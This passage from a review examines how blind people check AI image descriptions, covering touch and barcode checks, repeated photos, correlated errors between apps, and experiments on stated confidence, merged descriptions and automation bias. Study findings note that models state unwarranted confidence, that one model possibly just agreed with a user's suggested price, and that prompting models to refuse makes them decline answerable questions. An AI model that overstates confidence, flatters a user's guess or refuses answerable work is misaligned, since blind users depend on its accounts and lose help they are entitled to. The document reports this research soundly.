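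### Touch, sound and trying it out

An app described a package to one interviewee as possibly an ice pop or ice-cream bar, but they felt the cellophane and knew it was a three-pack of corn on the cob. Another interviewee shakes tins and can more or less tell beans from tomatoes by the sound. A third doubted an app's description of a dress shirt as light blue because the material felt like that of the lavender one.

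Checks like these take seconds, need no help from anyone else and don't require sending a photo to a company. But they work only if the person has handled the object before and the wrong object would feel different from the right one. People can tell oregano from dill by smell, but usually only after someone has opened the jar, so smell helps little in a shop. Neither touch nor smell works for distant objects, such as a sign across the street.

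People can also test some answers by acting on them. One interviewee used Be My AI to read the extension number of their work phone so that their family could call in an emergency. They rang the number and reached the school counsellor instead. Such a test is safe only when a wrong answer does little harm. In the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, a participant looking for an exit used her cane to check whether the app was right about the door. Another said she would not use the app in the street because it would distract her from her surroundings.

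### What the user already knows

Blind users can often correct misread text from context. Software that reads printed text tends to mistake "m" for "rn", so a web address ends in "dot corn", which regular users automatically understand as "dot com". One person who heard "Heetos" knew that the packet said Cheetos. But when an app read "10/01" on a work document as 1 October instead of 10 January, the sentence still made sense, so context didn't reveal the error.

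Blind users can also catch errors when they know the place. One interviewee photographed a bar they knew well, and Be My AI listed brands that the bar didn't sell. Many interviewees learned what an app gets wrong by trying it on familiar things, and they advised beginners to start that way. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports from earlier research that blind people learn which errors a tool is prone to and then check for those.

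Such tests can show that an app is accurate enough for identifying soup, but they can hardly show that it is accurate enough for identifying tablets. Suppose a woman tries an app on 20 objects she knows, and it identifies them all correctly. An app that is wrong 14% of the time would pass that test about one time in 20, so she can't confidently rule out an error rate nearly that high. To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, she would need about 300 correct answers in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to objects and photos like the ones she tested.

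### Barcodes, new photos and repeated questions

One of the six people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scans a product's barcode before checking the AI's description. A barcode identifies the product through a database, so the result doesn't depend on whether a model can read the label. If the scan gives "beans", they check whether the AI also describes a tin of beans. They use the comparison to decide whether to believe the AI about things the barcode doesn't cover, such as the cooking instructions.

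An ordinary barcode identifies the product, not the individual packet, so it won't normally give the expiry date. Finding the barcode can also be slow. One person Alharbi and colleagues interviewed, who shops at a small Mexican store, has spent about six minutes looking for the barcode on an item that Seeing AI then didn't recognise. Checking by barcode is therefore least useful for imported and unusual goods, which may also be harder for models to recognise.

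Blind users can check a description by taking more photos. One person interviewed by Sakib and colleagues usually takes three or four from different angles and believes the answer if it comes back as "bottle" three times. This catches errors caused by glare or a label that is partly out of the frame, but not errors the model makes from every angle, as it might if it confuses two similar brands. Taking three or four photos of every object also takes a lot of time, and sometimes no photo works. A participant in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues tried many angles and distances on bottles without getting a clear picture.

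Asking the app to reconsider takes the least effort, but the reply is hard to interpret. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, one man asked whether the price on the label was actually $69.99, and the app then gave the right price. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had reread the label or merely agreed with him, since his question contained the answer. When a blind person asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was really a white cane, the app kept its wrong description. A model may also change a correct description when questioned.

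### Why a second app may repeat the mistake

When two apps disagree, the user learns that at least one is wrong, but not which. One interviewee photographed a room and was unsure what an object was after one app identified it as a clock and another as a hat. Another wanted to check Be My AI's description of the buttons on a grill, but Seeing AI couldn't help because the buttons had symbols instead of words.

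Agreement between two apps is reassuring only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each app misidentifies 10% of products. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of products. But if they always fail on the same products, both are wrong on 10%, and the second app never corrects the first, though it may give a different wrong answer.

Different models tend to fail on the same photos because a blurred label is hard for all of them. In the test of four models on blind people's product photos, GPT-4.1 failed on about 16% of all photos and Gemini on about 19%. If these failures were unrelated, the two models would have failed on the same photo about 3% of the time. But both failed mostly on flawed photos. If their failures were unrelated only among photos with a similar number of flaws, the published accuracy figures imply an overlap of about 4.6%.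 The real overlap is probably larger, because some flawed photos are harder than others. Three of the four models mistook the badly framed Sprite Zero for Pepsi, so a person who consulted two of those three would have heard the same wrong answer twice.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. Across pairs of models, the average was 60% in the HELM collection of test results and 42% in one from Hugging Face, both at least about double the paper's baselines. Agreement was stronger between models from the same company and between more accurate models. The paper tested language models, so the rates for photos may differ. The rates also don't show how often both models are wrong.

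The table uses the 60% figure for two models that are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 products. The overlaps are invented.

| Share of one model's mistakes that fall where the other is also wrong | Both wrong | Both give the same wrong answer | Both right | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 10 | 6 | 810 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 850 | 3.4% |
| 90% | 90 | 54 | 890 | 5.7% |

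A second app helps even in the last row, where agreement lowers the chance of error from 10% to 5.7%. But the man with the heart tablets needs an app that is right about 99% of the time, so he could act on an agreed answer only in the first row, and he has no practical way to find out which row applies to his apps. A different kind of tool, such as the portable scanner that one interviewee uses for letters, probably shares fewer mistakes with the first app than another app built on a similar model would. Each extra app also takes time and may send the photo to one more company.

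### Asking a person

A sighted person can check nearly any visible fact, and interviewees often asked for such checks during everyday activities. One asked the driver picking them up about the colour of their shirt. Another doubted Be My AI's report of a vending machine in the staff room, asked colleagues once they had finished talking, and learned that there was one. A third checked answers with a partner and found that the app read text poorly on colourful packaging, which also helped them judge later answers.

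Blind users often have nobody with them to check a description. In Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' ten-day diary study, people were alone in 67% of their uses of the app. They can video-call a volunteer instead, as one person Sakib and colleagues interviewed does when the AI is "acting weird" about a document or money.

Asking a person for help also means showing them the document. One interviewee's father pointed out where to aim the camera at a utility bill so that the app could read the amount due without capturing the account number. Dey and colleagues found that some people value AI for personal matters they would rather not show to anyone they know. This keeps the picture from people they know, but it goes to a company whose handling of it they can't easily inspect. One participant became less wary of photographing a card because "convenience kind of wins".

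These checks are harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Sakib and colleagues point out that a user can't check an agent's scheduling decision by taking three photos, and that by the time she calls a volunteer, the agent may already have sent the message or confirmed the purchase.

### An experiment with fifteen products

Interviews and surveys reveal only the errors that people caught. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) also counted the errors that participants missed. The 12 participants, aged 32 to 70, included three who were totally blind, five with some light perception and four who were legally blind, some of whom could use their remaining sight.

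Each participant received 15 products at home, including Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, two flavours of LaCroix sparkling water, dill and oregano, and several bags of crisps. The researchers listed the products at the start. Participants picked up one product at a time and photographed it with an app that the researchers had trained to recognise these products. If the app returned "Don't know", they took more photos until it gave a label. They then judged whether the label was right and how certain they were. After all 15 products, they repeated the task in a new order.

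The app was right 76% of the time. The table gives the average results per participant over both rounds.

| Participant's decision | Number of products | Certain or very certain |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right label | 21.83 | 90% |
| Accepted a wrong label | 3.67 | 84% |
| Rejected a wrong label | 3.17 | 76% |
| Rejected a right label | 0.83 | 40% |

On average, participants caught 49% of the wrong labels, though individuals varied widely. Checking still helped, since the labels they accepted were right about 86% of the time, compared with 76% for the app alone. (The 86% is approximate because the averages in the table add up to 29.5 instead of 30.) But participants were about as certain of the wrong labels they accepted as of the right ones.

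Practice didn't improve detection. Participants caught 51% of the errors in the first round and 46% in the second, which wasn't a significant difference. In the second round they decided faster, taking 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8, and felt less certain, partly because the app sometimes gave the same product a different label. They had no obvious way to learn from the first round, because they weren't told which of their judgements had been right.

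Eight of the 12 participants nevertheless disagreed that errors were hard to identify. The errors people notice are often the easy ones. One participant knew at once that the app had confused diced tomatoes with chicken broth, because broth is more liquid. Another noticed that the app had called both LaCroix cans apricot, so one label had to be wrong. A participant who accepted "Coca-Cola" for a Diet Coke didn't notice the error, and so wouldn't have remembered it as hard to identify.

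The 49% isn't a general rate, since it depends on how many of the products feel alike. People at home know what they have bought and where they keep it, which should help them catch errors. But Hong and Kacorri asked participants to judge every label, which people rarely do in ordinary use. Their interviews covered 20 pairings of a participant with an app they used, and in nine of these the participant never verified the output. One man said of Seeing AI, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it." American banknotes are all the same size, so he couldn't have checked by touch. The app in the study was also a simple recogniser that gave short labels, and the researchers suspect that errors in the long descriptions of newer apps are harder to find.

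### Is "over-trust" a fair description?

Hong and Kacorri connect their results with earlier research on blind people's "overtrust" in AI, including the experiment in which people invented explanations for wrong captions. The diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gives some support to the idea of overtrust, since they found high trust and satisfaction although accuracy varied considerably between scenarios.

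Some researchers object that the term "automation bias" makes blind people sound passive and blames them for a fault in the technology. *Misfitting With AI*, by Alharbi and colleagues, treats errors partly as a mismatch between blind users and systems trained mostly on sighted people's photos. It describes checking as a skill that blind people have developed, and questions whether they should have to do it. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), which concerns blind people who make 3D models, says that cases where users accept wrong output are "not failures of user judgment" but the result of systems that give them no accessible way to detect errors. A Danish master's thesis, *Når generativ AI fejler* (2025), calls its six blind participants "technology hackers" for the way they combine tools.

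There is good evidence, at least from their own accounts, that blind users check descriptions more carefully when more is at stake. One person Sakib and colleagues interviewed always double-checks medicine, but doesn't care whether a can of soda is Coke or Pepsi. Participants in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues likewise turned to sighted people for help with medication.

Such people can still miss half of the wrong labels in an experiment, because knowing when to rely on an app is a different skill from spotting a particular error. Someone who is good at judging when to rely on an app can still have no way to catch a wrong label when two cans feel identical. Hong and Kacorri's participants had nothing at stake, so accepting a wrong label was not over-reliance for them, just as it was not for the man with the soup tins.

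Their certainty is harder to defend. The accepted labels that participants felt certain about were right about 86% of the time, almost exactly the same rate as for all the labels they accepted. Hong and Kacorri offered only four levels of certainty, from "very certain" to "very uncertain", and participants may have used the words loosely. Still, someone who waits until she feels sure when the stakes are high would have gained almost no protection from doing so, and would have been safer phoning the pharmacist.

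## Ways for a model to signal doubt

Blind users' own certainty does little to protect them from wrong labels, so an app could warn them when an answer rests on weak evidence. It could state how confident the model is, offer several descriptions to compare, or decline to answer. All of these can make people more doubtful, but they help only if people doubt wrong answers more than right ones.

### Calibration or suspicion

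Suppose an app makes 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and its user doubts 20 at random (all figures are invented). A general warning that AI makes mistakes might lead her to doubt 60, still at random. A good signal would lead her to doubt three times as many of the wrong claims as before, but the same number of the right ones.

| | Wrong claims doubted | Right claims doubted | Doubts that are justified | Errors among the claims she accepts |
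|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 10% | 10% |
| General warning | 6 of 10 | 54 of 90 | 10% | 10% |
| Good signal | 6 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 25% | 5% |

The general warning triples the number of errors she catches, but she also doubts 36 more correct claims, and the claims she still accepts are as likely to be wrong as before. Researchers can't distinguish a good signal from a general warning if they measure only caught errors or a fall in trust. They also need to know how people treated the correct claims.

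### Stating confidence in a caption

In the online experiment by MacLeod and colleagues, each of the ten computer-written tweet captions came with a statement of the software's confidence. The researchers drew on psychological studies of framing. In one of these, about surgery, people were more cautious when they heard the chance of dying than when they heard the chance of surviving. A caption that states its chance of being wrong might make people more cautious in the same way. Each participant heard one of four styles throughout. For a caption about a cat with a confidence of 80%, the key phrases were:

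| | Chance of being right | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In numbers | "an 80% chance" | "a 20% chance I'm wrong" |
| In words | "really confident" | "a small chance I could be wrong" |

Stating the chance of being wrong lowered trust in the four captions that clashed with their tweets from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale, equivalent to one rating in five falling by one point. Trust didn't change for the four captions that suited their tweets or for the captions overall. Stating the chance in numbers rather than words made no significant difference.

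The effect was small, but it was not just general suspicion. Participants also rated how much each caption helped them understand the image, on a five-point scale. When they heard the chance of error, they rated clashing captions less helpful (3.4 instead of 3.8) and fitting captions more helpful (4.0 instead of 3.8), whereas general suspicion would have lowered both ratings.

However, the wording helped people tell fitting captions from clashing ones, not correct captions from incorrect ones. Two of the four fitting captions, about the bear and the broccoli, were wrong. The evidence for the effect may also be weaker than reported. The statistics imply that the test treated 400 ratings of clashing captions as independent, although each of the 100 participants gave four of them.

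The level of stated confidence made almost no difference to trust, which averaged 2.0 for high-confidence captions and 1.96 for low-confidence ones. In the researchers' earlier interviews, one man called the confidence statements the least useful information he heard, and a woman laughed at software that only "thinks" a plate holds pasta and broccoli.

Participants would have benefited from heeding the low confidence figures. The software gave four of the ten captions a confidence of 25% or less, and all four were wrong. It gave another four a confidence above 90%, and two of those were wrong, including the one that mistook the alligator for a horse with 98% confidence. In the version that put the chance of error into words, this caption began "There's no way I'm wrong about this". The researchers picked these tweets as extreme cases, so the error rates don't describe the software in general.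 But the errors do show that cautious wording can't help when the confidence figure behind it is badly wrong.

### Hedged answers from language models

The captioning software gave each caption a separate confidence score, but language models can also express doubt within their answers, with phrases such as "it appears to be". *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the models then available to the public seldom did so, even when their answers were wrong. The researchers could prompt the models to express confidence, but on average 47% of the confident answers were wrong. The other 53% were right, which is below even the 60% chance that the man with the soup tins needs before he opens one. Those models are now old, and the error rate would be lower on easier questions.

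Zhou and colleagues also found in experiments that people relied heavily on the models' answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. People apparently rely on a plain statement about as much as on a confident one, so they can read the absence of a hedge as a sign of accuracy. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, by Chen, Iyer and Pavel, describes a blind woman who judged the description of a chart about Taylor Swift's albums to be very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be". That description was among those with the most factual errors in the study.

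Training may be partly responsible for the missing hedges. Developers train models on people's judgements of which text is better, and Zhou and colleagues found that these people were biased against texts that expressed uncertainty. A model trained on their judgements would learn to leave out hedges.

More recent models still overstate their confidence, though their confidence scores are somewhat informative. Madhusudhan and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and counted any answer with a score of 3 or lower as a refusal. On the altered science questions, this raised the share of unanswerable questions declined from 4.9% to 39% for GPT-5 and from 1.2% to 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of answerable questions answered correctly fell by only 5.5 percentage points for GPT-5 and 3 for Claude. GPT-5 still answered 61% of the unanswerable questions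 with a confidence of 4 or 5.

A score is also hard to interpret if its meaning changes with the task. The cut-off that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions for Claude was 1 on the science images and 4 on long documents. A user who applied the document cut-off to images would distrust nearly everything the model told her, while using the image cut-off on documents would make her miss most of the warnings.

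### Comparing several descriptions

Besides a model's statements about its own confidence, disagreement between descriptions of the same photo can signal doubt, and it doesn't require any model to judge itself. Many blind people already compare apps, but they have to run each one and remember its description. Chen, Iyer and Pavel built a tool that automates the comparison. It sends a photo and a question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three times each. Newer models have since replaced all three. Another model breaks the nine descriptions into separate facts and merges them. In the merged description, a table might have "a marble or glass or wood top". The tool also briefly summarizes where the models agree, where they disagree, and which details come from only one of them.

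Fifteen blind people tested the tool, nine totally blind and six with some light perception. The researchers picked nine difficult images. Three showed things that models tend to misread, such as maps and charts, three were poor photos, and three involved questions of taste. Each participant got a single description for three images, a list of nine descriptions for another three, and the merged version with its summary for the other three. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable.

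| | One description | List of nine | Merged version and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Rated reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |
| Flags on false or speculative claims | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Flags on claims that were sound | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Share of those flags that were mistaken | 21.7% | 19.8% | 12.5% |

The last three rows leave out flags on matters of opinion and a few irrelevant remarks. "Speculative" claims are those nobody could confirm from the image alone.

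More flags and lower ratings could both result from general suspicion, so the mistaken flags are better evidence of whether participants were spotting real errors. With the merged version, participants raised 81 more flags on factual claims than with one description, and only 8 of those fell on sound claims. People who had only become more suspicious would have flagged far more sound claims, unless most of what the models wrote was wrong.

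It is less clear whether participants' flags became more accurate. The share of mistaken flags fell from 21.7% to 12.5%, but the higher figure reflects only five mistakes with the single description, and two fewer would have made the shares almost equal. The data support a narrower claim, that participants raised many more justified flags without becoming less accurate.

The comparison also gave people more errors to find. If nine descriptions each contain a different error, a person who hears all nine can notice nine errors instead of one. Part of the rise in justified flags must come from this. For the same reason, the flags can't show what share of the errors people missed, and those are the errors that would mislead them.

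The reliability ratings moved in a sensible direction for these images, which were deliberately difficult and so should get lower ratings than usual. Before the test, participants had rated AI descriptions in general at 4.56 on the same scale. They then rated single descriptions of the difficult images at 5.78 and the merged versions at 3.93. But the study had no easy images, so it can't show whether the tool would also lower trust in descriptions that deserve to be trusted. That could happen, because models leave out different things even when they make no mistakes. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

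The tool also reveals an error only when the models disagree. When participants used the merged version, they based 112 of their 118 flags on inconsistency. One woman said she felt "pretty secure" about points on which all the models agreed. But different models often make the same mistake on the same blurred label, so those points could be wrong without her having any reason to doubt them. Asking one model several times works even less well. Madhusudhan and colleagues put each question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten times and counted it as a refusal if no answer won a majority. On the science images, this separated answerable from unanswerable questions slightly worse than chance, because the model could give the same unsupported answer repeatedly.

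The tool could also attach percentages to the variants, such as "marble (56%)", meaning that five of the nine descriptions mentioned marble. A listener could easily hear this as a 56% chance that the table top is marble, which nobody has measured. Five participants preferred hearing which models supported a claim, four preferred percentages, four wanted neither, and two liked phrases such as "well-supported", which several others found ambiguous.

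Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred hearing variations to hearing one description, and 11 ranked the summary first. Thirteen found the full list too much to process, since a screen reader reads it one line at a time and the listener has to remember the earlier lines. Even a summary takes longer to hear than a single description, so it makes more sense for a medicine label than for a tin of soup.

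Disagreement between models can be useful even if the tool can't settle it, because it shows the user what to check. One participant heard one model describe a medicine bottle as square and another describe it as round. He pointed out that if he were holding the bottle, he could feel its shape and would then trust the mistaken model less. A single description would have given him no reason to feel the shape before believing the stated strength, which he couldn't check by touch.

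Comparing answers also exposes judgements that sound like facts. When the researchers asked Gemini whether some clothes matched, it said not really. When they asked whether the clothes went well together, it called them a fairly standard casual combination. Either answer alone would have sounded like a fact about the clothes. The tool helped little with descriptions of people, because the models either refused to describe them or gave vague details, such as well-defined eyebrows.

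Another way to reveal inconsistencies is to let people explore an image by touch instead of listening to a single caption. *Beyond Being Accurate* reports that ImageExplorer, a system that does this by presenting an image in several layers, made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors. This is a good sign, but it is hard to interpret without knowing whether they also became more sceptical of accurate captions. The caption and the labels on parts of the image can also share a mistake if the same software produces both.

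### Declining to answer

When a photo doesn't show the answer, it may be safest for a model to decline. Models seldom do this without being told to, so Huh and colleagues instructed six models to work out whether a question was unanswerable, for instance because the photo was too blurry, and to decline if it was. They used their full set of 600 questions, 230 of them marked as unanswerable. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates.

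| Model | Instruction to decline | Unanswerable questions declined (of 230) | Answerable questions declined (of 370) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | No | 32 | 9 |
| Gemini | Yes | 117 | 63 |
| GPT-4V | No | 189 | 97 |
| GPT-4V | Yes | 202 | 135 |

Both models are out of date, but they illustrate how much the same instruction can differ in value. It made Gemini decline 85 more unanswerable questions at the cost of 54 answerable ones. GPT-4V was already declining often, so the instruction gained only 13 and lost 38. (GPT-4V's figures are less certain, because another table in the paper divides its refusals differently.)

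Whether these trades are worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose that every answer to an unanswerable question would have been wrong, that every lost answer would have been right, and that the user would have acted on all of them. For the soup, a right answer is worth 2 and a wrong one costs 3:

- With Gemini, the instruction saves 85 × 3 = 255 and loses 54 × 2 = 108, a net gain of 147.
- With GPT-4V, it saves 13 × 3 = 39 and loses 38 × 2 = 76, a net loss of 37.

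For the heart tablets, where a right answer is worth 10 and a wrong one −1,000, the instruction is well worth having with either model. A single rule for all questions will therefore be too cautious for questions about soup or too bold for questions about tablets. The user knows which one she is asking about, but the app may not have that information.

The assumptions exaggerate both the harm and the benefit of declining to answer. Models got some answerable questions wrong, so declining those would have done no harm. Expert describers answered 99 of the 230 questions that crowd workers had marked as unanswerable, so a model that declines one of these may be withholding something a skilled person could have worked out from the photo.

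Newer models show a similar trade-off. Madhusudhan and colleagues had a second copy of GPT-5 check each answer and replace doubtful ones with a refusal. This raised the share of unanswerable science questions it declined from 4.9% to 62%, but lowered the share of answerable ones it got right from 68% to 54%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when the researchers asked it to reason, before answering, about whether the evidence was available. It declined 63% of the unanswerable science questions and answered 64% of the others correctly, slightly more than before. The same method worked less well on long documents, where correct answers fell from 67% to 46%.

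An obviously broken question is easier for a model to reject than a sensible question about a bad photo. Even with strong instructions to decline, Claude declined only 43% of the questions for which the researchers had blurred, darkened or partly covered the image, compared with 79% of those they had rewritten to ask for something the image could not provide.

A refusal doesn't show that the model has detected a lack of evidence. Suresh and colleagues instructed three small models to refuse only dangerous requests, then asked them harmless questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying images. The smallest model refused 10 to 13 percentage points more often than without the instruction. Further training increased refusals more than instructions did, but some of the resulting replies contained both a refusal and an attempted answer.

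A refusal to answer is more useful when the app gives the reason, because a user who can't see the photo otherwise has to guess it. The photo may be blurred, the app may have classed a bank letter as sensitive, or the answer may be printed on the other side of the box. Taking the same photo again is likely to fix only the blur.

### Repeated caveats and advice on the next photo

Users also tire of warnings. Blind raters in a study by Huh and colleagues found GPT-4V's frequent remarks about blurry photos repetitive and unnecessary, because they already knew their photos were often poor. They made an exception for remarks that explained why the model couldn't answer, which give the user information specific to the question.

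The best explanations suggest something the user can do. Human experts made a suggestion in 27% of their answers to unanswerable questions but only 6% of their answers to answerable ones. GPT-4V made suggestions more often but less selectively, in 63% and 35% of its answers respectively, and some were about taking a better photo. Gemini rarely made any (7% and 2%).

Advice on the next photo can make a refusal worthwhile even when little is at stake. In the soup example, the instruction to decline made GPT-4V worse because it lost 38 useful answers. If a second photo recovered half of them, the loss would fall from 76 to 38, just under the saving of 39. This ignores the effort of taking the second photo, which good advice reduces. If the model says only that the photo isn't good enough, the user has to guess what to change. "Tilt the box away from the light" gives her a movement to make, as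 it did for the participant with the chocolate bar.

### One blurred photo, claim by claim

In this invented example, a blind woman photographs a medicine box and asks what it is and how strong it is. The photo is slightly blurred, glare covers part of the label, and only the front of the box is in view. A fluent model might reply that this is an unopened box of 24 ibuprofen 400 mg tablets that expires in March 2027. The table examines each part of that reply.

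| Claim | What the photo shows | What a good description would say |
|---|---|---|
| It is ibuprofen. | Large, legible print | "The large print on the front reads 'ibuprofen'." |
| The strength is 400 mg. | Glare over the first digit | "The strength ends in '00 mg'. Glare hides the first digit, so it could be 200 or 400." |
| There are 24 tablets. | A blurred number, possibly 24 or 21 | Nothing, unless she asks for the number of tablets |
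| It expires in March 2027. | No date in view | Nothing at first; if she asks, "The front shows no expiry date. Try the ends of the box." |
| The box is unopened. | One closed flap; the other is out of view | Nothing, because she can feel both flaps |

The description needs one more sentence right after the strength: "Tilt the top of the box away from the light and take another photo of the same side." The description mentions the glare once, where it affects the answer, and leaves out the blur, which didn't stop the model from reading the name.

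It also gives her the legible part of the number instead of a percentage. If seven in ten such boxes contain 400 mg tablets (an invented figure), a model that always guessed 400 would be right 70% of the time, well short of the 91% she needed in the earlier medicine example. The number almost certainly ends in "00 mg", and she may be able to work out the first digit herself. If she has only ever bought the 200 mg tablets, she has good reason to think the hidden digit is a 2. If she keeps both strengths, she knows she has to take the second photo before she swallows anything.

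## Warnings, training and rules

Even when a model signals its uncertainty well, the user still has to make the decision. Researchers have mostly tried to change operators' behaviour. They have shown trainees how an aid fails, held people responsible for their results, and made them commit to a judgement before seeing the advice. They tested these remedies on people who could check the advice against gauges or pictures, unlike a blind person using AI to read a medicine box.

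### Practising with an aid that fails

Letting operators see an aid fail works better than telling them it can fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in the simulated spacecraft with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. They warned every student that the aid could fail and told them all to cross-check the system. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how many faults they had detected. The other half trained with an aid that caught every fault.

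In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid caught nine faults in a row and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. Those who had seen it fail also opened more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute instead of 14. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did almost equally well (22% and 18% missed it). The warned students had apparently learned as much from one failure during the test as the others had from their training.

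The training did not carry over to the aid's diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with similar rates in both groups. Training also failed to carry over in the opposite direction in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, where trainees who met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look around more while the aid was silent.

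Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, warned all 88 of their students to cross-check every diagnosis from an automated aid. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, nine of the 44 students who had not seen it fail before followed it, compared with two of the 44 who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. Whether the aid gave five or 20 correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. The early failure also lowered students' trust, which was still below that of the other students after 15 correct diagnoses.

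Seeing an aid fail lowers an operator's estimate of its accuracy and makes her look at the readings more. A blind user has no readings, so only the lower estimate can help her, and only if it is accurate. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time, but it fails twice in ten uses during training, which leaves people believing that it is right 80% of the time. In the earlier medicine example, a right answer gained 10, a wrong one lost 100 and a check took away 2. An operator who believes the 80% figure checks every time and gains 7.5 per use on average, compared with 4.5 if she never checked. The same belief puts the blind user below her threshold of 0.91 for acting on the answer, so she leaves the tablets alone and gains nothing, when acting would have gained her 4.5 on average.

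Training for blind users should therefore show failures about as often as they occur in ordinary use. Beginners already practise on objects they know. A sighted trainer could also add products they don't know and, after each answer, tell them what the product is. People who practised with alarms made fairly accurate estimates because they got such feedback, and the lack of it may explain why practice didn't help in the experiment with 15 products.

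A trainer could also have the user photograph each product in good light and then in poor light, since a blind person may be able to recognise some causes of bad photos, such as a dim kitchen or a crinkly packet. The session should include descriptions that leave out an allergen as well as ones that name the wrong product. If the spacecraft results carry over, users trained only on wrong names may not learn to suspect that a detail is missing.

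### Telling people to check

Of the interventions that Skitka tried on her 144 students, only a lesson about the errors had any effect. She gave them three versions of the training:

| What students learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must verify them | 3.31 |
| They must verify them, and how omission and commission errors come about | 2.59 |

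The difference between "could" and "must" was not significant. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, which made no difference either. Students who had learned about the errors still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

Training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that the bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", but the lesson cut commission errors by about a third, and in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, a single experience of failure was associated with a drop from 20% to under 5%.

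General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini have long displayed a line saying that the AI can make mistakes and users should check its answers. Skitka's "Verify" prompt was much the same, and it did not help students even though they could check by glancing at a gauge on the same screen.

Even when blind users can check AI output, it usually takes them more effort than it takes sighted users. Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, interviewed 14 blind people who use AI tools and online forums to solve computer problems. The AI tools sometimes gave made-up or contradictory information, which made verifying more work. Kodandaram and colleagues also cite earlier research in which blind people using screen readers took an average of 106 seconds to get through search results, compared with about 36 seconds for sighted people.

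If a check takes three times as much effort, *k* in the earlier rule rises from 2 to 6, and checking stops being worthwhile at 94% accuracy instead of 98%. A blind user who checks an app's claims less often than a sighted user may be judging correctly that the extra checks aren't worth the effort.

### Making people answer for their results

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that students showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But in the 1998 cockpit experiment by Mosier and colleagues, holding pilots accountable did not significantly change what they did. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people.

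In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when the researchers held them accountable.

Accountability probably works by making people feel more of the loss their mistakes would cause. The radiologist in the earlier example stopped checking too soon because she felt only a tenth of the harm from a missed cancer. A supervisor who reviewed her misses could correct that. A blind woman who takes the wrong tablets already bears the whole loss, so accountability would not help her in this way.

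Accountability could affect her more if she were reading a letter for her employer, since the employer would bear part of the loss. But it would not help her tell whether the app had read the letter correctly. She could only ask a colleague or stop using the app, so accountability would mainly help if a colleague was available.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which are ways of making people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 online participants photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave suggestions, but for one meal in four it suggested replacing something other than the main source of carbohydrates.

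Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation and sometimes a statement of the AI's confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs: deciding before they saw the suggestion, with the option to revise afterward; waiting 30 seconds for it; or clicking a button if they wanted to see it. The designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
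|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people follow wrong advice less often, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Those meals were a quarter of the total, so a gain of 19 percentage points on them should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, but it rose by only one. The published averages imply that people using the forcing designs found the right ingredient on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. The designs seem to have led people to reject some good advice along with the bad.

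Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11% on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. Others went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient, the easier part of the task.

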